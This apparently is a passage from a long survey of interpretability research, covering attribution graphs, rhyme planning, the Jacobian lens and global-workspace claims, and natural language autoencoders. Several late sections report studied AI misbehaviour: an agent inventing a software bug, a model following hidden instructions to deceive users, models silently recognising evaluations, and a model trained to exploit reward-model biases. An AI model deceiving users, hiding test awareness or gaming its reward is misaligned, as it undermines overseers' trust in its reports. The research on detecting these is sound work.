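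The researchers found families of features that each respond to a certain range of character counts. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The features mark positions along a single curve that occupies only a few dimensions of the model's activations. The model adds up token lengths to compute its position on the curve, and attention heads then "twist" the curve to help calculate how much room is left. The researchers tested this account with interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they liken to visual illusions.

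An attribution graph would show the character count as many separate detectors, but it is shorter and more accurate to say that the model stores one quantity on a curve. Transcoders, like sparse autoencoders, are designed to produce separate, rarely active features, and they do so even when the underlying pattern is continuous. The modular addition networks, which represent numbers on circles, are a similar case.

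*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks how such a curve forms in a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks. The curve appeared at about the same time as the model's predictions became accurate. Early in training, removing the part of the activations that would later hold the curve had no effect. As the curve took shape, removing that part did more and more damage.

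### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these cases the diagrams cover only a small part of what the model computes. The researchers offer the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common those mechanisms are.

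The biggest gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention. They take the attention weights from the real run as given, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how an induction head finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model picked the option already marked as correct, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. The couplet's graph has the same gap, since an attention head must carry the rhyme from "it" to the line break. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain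 attention weights by interactions between features and to include these explanations in the graphs.

The second gap is error terms, which influence other nodes but which nobody can label or trace to their causes. In one test, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not determine what caused the refusal. The transcoder is likely to do worst on text that differs this much from its training data.

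The replacement model can also reach the right output in a different way from the original. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

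### Rhymes in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the couplet experiment in full, because the model and its transcoder are private. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, several other groups have since reimplemented the method, and EleutherAI wrote its own library.

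*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tests five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for planning. To count as planning, a representation of a future word must cause the model both to output that word later (forward planning) and to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning). In one simple test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model did this reliably. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but making such features five times as strong helped a great deal.

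In couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen models wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the models attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound. This is close to what Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Claude. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another poem, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. The models planned forward but showed little evidence of backward planning, although a few features did seem to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

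Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also tested the line break, but without a transcoder. Both studies replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, then let the model write the next line. The table shows their results beside Anthropic's, though the tests differ.

| Model | Change at the line break | Result |
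|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a planned word | 70 per cent of lines ended in it |
| Gemma-3-27B | Copy activations at the best layer | 63 per cent of lines took the other rhyme |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Copy activations at any one layer | Almost none did |
| Gemma 2 2B | Copy activations at every layer | 11 of 1,260 lines did, against 4 with no change |

Ma and Rui also trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In all three model families they tested, the probes worked better in larger models. These included Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although those two models made almost no use of the information at the line break and relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

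In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the line break. Up to about layer 30, changing the activations on the last word changes the rhyme, and after that only changes at the line break do. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching all five along the path from the last word changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of lines. The main result is based on only five pairs of prompts, and the 95 per cent interval for the 63 per cent figure runs from 48 to 78 per cent.

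*What's the plan?* (2026) reached a compatible result with steering. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model tested, but steering at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone can't explain the difference, since steering at the line break didn't work in Llama-3.1-70B, which is much larger than either.

Jacopin tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and also tried steering them with transcoder features. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, a word injected at the line break became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme did not change. Claude usually put the injected word at the end of the line. The choice of features may explain part of the difference. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished poem, while Jacopin looked for features that directly promote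 a rhyming word, which may be features for outputting the word immediately. Jacopin also found nothing with the patching test, which does not depend on this choice. Jacopin interprets the results as limiting where Lindsey and colleagues' finding applies, not as refuting it.

In Jacopin's controls, random features also had their greatest effect at the last token before the output, because nothing comes between that token and the next word. So an effect at a single position is not enough to show planning. The result for Claude is more convincing because the position that mattered was several words before the rhyme.

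### Circuits made of neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and don't reproduce the model's computation exactly, so it matters whether the tracing needs them. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than transcoder features, but for that comparison they set all weak neuron activations to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that this left out the obvious test of running the same kind of tracing on neurons with their activations unchanged.

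They first tried it on a grammar task in which Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right form, which is roughly the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier studies had used the combined output of each layer's neurons. Using each neuron's activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate way of scoring each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

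Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Anthropic's examples, a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used features for Texas to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", and that replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing each of the other groups also changed the top answer, except for the group representing the general idea of a state.

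The intermediate step through Texas appears in two models and with two kinds of unit, which suggests that it does not come from the transcoder. However, the researchers knew Anthropic's categories when they chose the 23 neurons, so their selection could explain part of the match. A stronger test would have people sort all 257 neurons without knowing which groups to expect. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

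## A search for a global workspace in Claude

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic asked more broadly whether Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report, hold on to and reason with, while the rest of its processing runs without them. The idea came from a theory about the human brain. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the most important tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

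Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Most of what they do is unconscious. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processors. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind or use it for the task at hand. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons, in which entry to the workspace, called ignition, is sudden and all-or-nothing. "Access" refers to how information can be used, and researchers disagree about how it relates to subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) acknowledges that the findings do not settle whether Claude is conscious.

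Gurnee and colleagues took five properties from the theory. The contents of a workspace should be available for report, respond to instructions, carry the intermediate steps of reasoning, serve many different operations, and be unnecessary for routine processing. They selected representations by the first property alone, looking for ones that were ready to be put into words, and then tested them for the other four. The theory could have failed these tests, since there is no obvious guarantee that a model reasons with the same representations it could put into words. The study is top-down in that it started from a theory, but its readings are open-ended, because the only list of concepts was the model's own vocabulary.

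### A lens for words the model could say

To select the representations, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to translate the outputs of neurons into words. If someone changes the residual stream slightly at a middle layer, the final layer changes slightly too, both at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each final number changes for a small change in each middle one. The lens averages these tables over 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

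Jₗ = E[∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)]

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, L is the final layer, and E is the average over samples, over tokens t, and over every token t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by Jₗ and then turn the result into token probabilities, as the model does after its last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jₗh))

W is the matrix that gives each token a score, norm rescales its input, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

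Averaging over contexts matters because a concept's effect in one text depends partly on what the model is doing there. Suppose a small push along direction A raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of two texts, while a push along direction B raises the score of "eight" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other. B has the larger effect in both texts, but its average effect is 0 and A's is 1, so the lens keeps A and discards B.

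An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out Jₗ and decodes a middle layer as if it were the last one. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, then "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It often skipped the intermediate steps and showed the answer, which is what its training rewards.

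The Jacobian lens can only identify concepts that have their own token. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two entries, and a reader has to notice that they belong together. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by describing activations in whole sentences, but they require more compute and their descriptions can include made-up details.

Each token has a direction in the residual stream, given by a row of the matrix WJₗ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points produced by adding nonnegative multiples of a few directions, usually at most 25. With three directions in a plane and a limit of one, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set. The method resembles a sparse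 autoencoder whose directions come from the vocabulary instead of training.

In most of the experiments, the researchers swap two concepts. They measure how much of each concept's token direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 4 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby" would then have 1 of "soccer" and 4 of "rugby".

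### Report, control and reasoning

The researchers first checked that the lens worked as intended. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

They then built representations of concepts without the lens and split each one into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. But when they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

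Gurnee and colleagues tested control by telling the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in the lens output at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared. When they told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it anyway.

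The tests of reasoning used questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the right new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5.

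Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has worked out the answer. If the animal swap changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. The researchers also built representations of the middle steps without the lens and split them, as before, into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed 61 per cent of the answers. Swapping the remainder, which had most of the variance, changed 28 per cent, and only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space values fixed.

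The lens also showed Sonnet 4.5 planning a rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model had "fight" in its J-space at the start of the next line, which it ended with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space made it write "morning light". The planned rhyme also changed the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen found little of this backward planning in couplets by Qwen models.

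If many operations share one representation, the same swap should work for all of them. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there in a way that single tokens do not capture.

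### Spanish after the swap

The theory also predicts that routine processing does not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that did not name its language, then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence.

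The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so only the swap could show where the model used it.

However, a weakness of this experiment is that the researchers made the swap only on the question's tokens. When the model continued the passage, its attention heads could still read the unedited Spanish text and, soon, its own Spanish output. The model may have kept writing Spanish because the edit did not reach the information it was using, whether or not that information was in the J-space.

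A second experiment, on line lengths, partly answers this. The earlier study of line breaks had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line along a curve. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens. The line still broke in the same place when the researchers changed any value in the forties to one in the sixties at every token. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the edit changed the answer from F to S. The edit covered the whole text this time, but during ordinary writing the J-space contained nothing for it to change. The better evidence is therefore that the count was absent when the model only needed to break a line and appeared when it had to report the count or use it in a new way.

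### Removing the strongest directions

The researchers also removed J-space contents regardless of what they were. At every token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from the activation. They spared the directions for words the model was about to say, because removing those would damage the output directly. Anthropic describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, but about 25 directions are typically active at once, so much of it may have remained.

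Performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero under the heaviest version of this ablation. In a set of 14 tasks, the model still did about as well as before on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarising, analogies, sonnets and trivia. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, as one would expect if writing can do some of what the J-space does.

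Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. But the tasks also differ in a simpler way. In the tasks the model still did well, the answer is one of a few options or already in the prompt, while the tasks it did worse on require it to come up with its own words. Removing directions that promote words might make this harder even without a workspace. Trivia doesn't fit their interpretation well, because they elsewhere count one-step recall of facts as automatic.

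They also suggest that one could define automatic tasks in a language model as those that do not need the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would then be true by definition. It can be tested only if someone decides beforehand which tasks are automatic, and the researchers admit they cannot yet predict this for an arbitrary task.

### Capacity, broadcast and a switch in the middle layers

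The J-space has readable content only in the middle of the model, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through. To estimate how much it holds, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from J-lens directions, adding one at a time until the next helped less than a random direction would. They typically used about 25 directions, which together explained at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

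Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space within the first few items, before the model had read most of the list. The model seems to have been representing the category, which the lens can show only as many individual animal names.

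The researchers looked for broadcasting by measuring how strongly the next layer's neurons respond to different directions. In the middle layers, the neurons amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads also copied J-space contents from token to token. Removing these heads cut the model's success rate from 54 to 9 per cent in a test where it had to name a concept that the researchers had injected into its activations. This changed the model's top prediction for the next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for removing random heads.

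They tested for something like ignition by blending the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This measurement did not use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth. However, a stack of nonlinear layers could produce an abrupt switch without a workspace.

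### A prediction about training

If the model reasons with representations of things it could say, as the account proposes, then changing what it would say about a situation if asked should also change how it acts in that situation when nobody asks.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They stopped the model partway through thousands of tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained the model to answer with a short reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The training adjusted the model only to make the text of these reflections more likely, and the later tests never asked for one.

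In one test, an agent had invented a software bug, and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. Training reduced the average dishonesty score, where 0 is a full admission and 1 presents the bug as real, from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the lens more often before the model answered. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. In another test, the model received hidden instructions to mislead users. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23. Removing them also made the untrained model more deceptive, so part of the rise may be unrelated to the training.

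They also used the lens in safety audits, where it sometimes revealed that a model had recognised a test without saying so.

### A replication on an open model

Anthropic published assessments from several invited experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda considers four claims separately. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in some shared "cognitive space", and that the Jacobian lens finds it better than the logit lens does. Nanda is partly persuaded that the lens will be useful in practice, mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and takes no strong position on whether the space resembles a global workspace.

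Nanda also gives a reason such a space might exist that doesn't depend on a comparison with the brain. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves several facts about him before it is clear which ones will be needed. If "basketball" is always represented by the same direction, many later circuits can use it without each learning its own version. Some of those circuits will eventually make the model output "basketball", so a lens for finding future words should also detect that direction.

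With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda repeated many of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens computed from only 25 text samples. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think about something had a moderate effect on the lens output. Tests with other languages and misspelled words also worked. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks the weaker model or mistakes in the replication may be the reason. In questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step.

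Nanda counts this as a replication of the core claims. That seems somewhat generous, because the interventions on middle steps, which Nanda's commentary calls the most convincing evidence in the original study, did not clearly replicate. The two-step questions may have been too easy. If "Paris" is represented as roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, the model can find the answer without a separate middle step. The replication therefore supports using the lens to read concepts from another model, but the evidence for the claim about reasoning still comes mostly from Claude.

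The replication also found, unexpectedly, that four Chinese tokens appeared in the lens when Qwen read poetry, crossword clues or gibberish. Each is a single vocabulary entry for a whole phrase, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence". To test whether these tokens' directions affected the model's output, the group gave it "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and steered it away from them. The model normally explained the pun, but with steering it praised the nutritional benefits of eggs. Removing the directions instead of steering against them had little effect, and Nanda calls the finding preliminary. If the finding holds up, these tokens mark a decision to work out what kind of text the model is reading.

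### The theory's authors and the philosophers

Dehaene and Naccache regard the study as a landmark, though they are judging evidence for a theory they helped develop. They see close matches in reportability, limited capacity, broad connections and the division between deliberate and automatic processing. One difference they list is that the brain keeps information in the workspace active through loops between regions, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. They think depth may partly serve the same purpose, and that a model's reading of its own output is a kind of loop. Another difference is that the human workspace may depend on specialised neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its neurons with the model's other processing.

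In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition. They accept the later experiment with blended countries as evidence of an abrupt switch. But they still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", because full ignition also involves competition, in which one item blocks another from entering the workspace. In later tests, holding a concept in mind made mental arithmetic only moderately worse.

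Their suggestions also led to one of the more specific results. The model read a passage that implied a concept, such as France. In one task it had to name the concept, and in the other it had to name something else in the same category. Removing the concept's direction in the early workspace layers barely affected the first task, but in the second it made the model fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. Removing it in later layers made the model less likely to say the word in either task. If the early direction did nothing except promote its word, removing it should have made the word easier to avoid.

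Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that the model has a set of representations it can report and reason with. They think it is plausible but unproven that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what effects its contents have. A full global workspace would also need separate modules that the stream connects, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found any. The J-space might also only roughly approximate the real workspace, in which case estimates of the workspace's capacity could be too low.

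They also raise a problem with the evidence for broadcasting. The researchers used the lens to pick directions with large effects on later output, so it is not very surprising that those directions have large effects inside the model.

### What the lens favours by construction

In October 2026, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the lens prefers, whether or not the model has a workspace. An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them, and in four open models it looked quite different from the individual ones. For a direction v of length 1, the size of its effect after averaging is

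‖Jₗv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, measures how steady the effect is from one later token to the next, and context coherence, ρ_c, measures how similar it is in different texts. In the earlier example, direction B has an effect of size 3 in both texts but a context coherence of 0, so its product is 0. Direction A has an effect of size 1 and is fully coherent, so it ranks higher.

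The strongest directions in the lens are therefore those with large, steady and consistent effects. Each token's direction is a mixture of these, with more weight on the ones that promote that token. In the four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the top lens directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors. They also trained small transformers to track hidden states that moved around rings. As the theory predicted, states that lasted longer ranked higher in the lens, and states that rotated faster ranked lower. Their analysis covers the strongest directions of Jₗ, not the sparse combinations that define the J-space, and they tested only one middle layer of each language model.

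The formula for the lens does not include variance. Suppose activations vary along only two directions, with variance 1 along the first and 9 along the second. If the first has a steady effect and the effect of the second keeps changing sign, the lens selects only the first, which has 10 per cent of the variance. If the variances were swapped, the lens would be the same, but the first direction would have 90 per cent of the variance. So a small share of the variance is compatible with a workspace but is not evidence for one.

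### How much the selection could explain

Some of the reported properties follow at least partly from how the lens works. The link with report is built into its design. The lens also favors steady effects, and Ostrow and colleagues point out that this helps explain why it picks up a topic that stays active in the model while it copies a sentence, since a topic lasts longer than any one word. This preference cannot explain why the topic appeared after an instruction and almost never without one. The lens favors large effects too, which makes the evidence for broadcasting weaker than it looks, as Butlin and colleagues suspected.

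The evidence for flexible use is harder to explain away. The lens chooses a direction for "China" because it makes the word "China" more likely in many texts, which doesn't guarantee that the direction will lead to "Asia" when the question is about continents. The same is true of "ant" and the number 6. Selection for large effects could explain why a swap changes the answer, but not why the new answer is so often right for the concept swapped in. However, the low success rate in the larger test limits how general this result is.

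It is also hard to explain why removing the directions affected some tasks more than others by the way they were chosen alone. Removing directions with large, steady effects might be expected to disrupt everything, including fluent writing, but removing ten at every token did not. However, the lens favours directions that promote words, which could explain some of the difference in results between choosing an answer and composing one.

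A null model could separate these explanations. Each J-lens direction comes from multiplying the transpose of Jₗ by the output direction of one token. Researchers could use random output directions instead, producing directions with the same general bias towards large and steady effects but no link to any word. If neurons amplify these directions just as much, the broadcasting result comes mainly from the tool. If removing the ten strongest also ruins multi-step reasoning but not performance on multiple-choice questions, much of the evidence for selectivity comes from the tool too.

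## Explanations written by language models and research agents

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words for every token at every layer, and someone has to read the lists. Most other methods create the same bottleneck. A person who spent one minute labeling each of the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder would need about 250 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore increasingly have language models propose what a neuron, feature or activation means, and often have them test the proposals too. Language models can write a plausible account of almost anything, so the value of their explanations depends heavily on the tests.

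### Scoring a description of a neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the older GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what made it fire. A second model, which saw only the description, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The description's score measured how closely these predictions matched the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

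OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI attributed this partly to GPT-4, which explained neurons less well than people did and scored better when it looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions. But some neurons might also have no short description, because they responded to many unrelated things or to something people have no word for. This possibility fitted the superposition hypothesis. Agents have since written much better descriptions of neurons in newer Qwen models.

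*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on every text that refers to a concept and on no others. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and there was little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

Labelling has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million autoencoder features in GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Accuracy is still a problem. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, note that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. *Automating interpretability with agents* checked 50 such explanations and found that 19 failed at least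 one criterion. In seven of the failures, the explanation left out the feature's effect on the output, which seemed to be its main role. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) tests both what makes a feature fire and what the feature does to the output. For most features with reliable explanations of both, the two explanations differed.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder describes the whole activation at one token, instead of one neuron across many texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The activation verbalizer receives a prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor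 reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation scaled to length 1, z is the text, AR(z) is the reconstruction and E is the average over many activations and texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

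The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original activation. The verbalizer has no reference text to copy, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several texts for the same activation, and the reward for each is essentially the negative of its reconstruction error. If two texts lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.6, the average reward is −0.4, so training makes the first text more likely because its reward is above average, and the second less likely.

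This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer's output became increasingly garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer from moving too far from its starting point. The style of the explanations, and probably some of their assumptions, therefore comes from Claude Opus 4.5's guesses. The first stage of training brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

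### Tests on Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which a grader had to recover known information from the explanations. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the higher scores show that the explanations became more informative, but not that they revealed anything hidden.

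An intervention gave more direct evidence that the explanations capture something the model uses. The researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit with Opus 4.6. At the line break, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were incoherent. The edit might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan.

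The most useful finding from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 concerned early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

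The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is a good independent check, because the faulty examples existed whether or not the autoencoder worked. Retraining the model without them would have shown more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. More than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The rates tended to fall when prompts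 became more realistic, but they aren't estimates of how strongly the model believes it is in a test. In one scenario, the method detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing.

In another experiment, an agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify this motive without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help it do so. However, the natural language autoencoder's verbalizer, which describes activations in text, began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the biases. Some of what it wrote about them may have come from those weights rather than from the activations.

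### Good reconstruction from false text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the explanations often contain invented details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

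If the reconstructor produces almost the same activation for any text about a Korean chronicle, whichever king it names, then a wrong name has little effect on the verbalizer's score. Wrong names could even raise the score. If the verbalizer always names one king for legal records and another for stories, the reconstructor can learn to use the name to distinguish the two, and the false names will improve the score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

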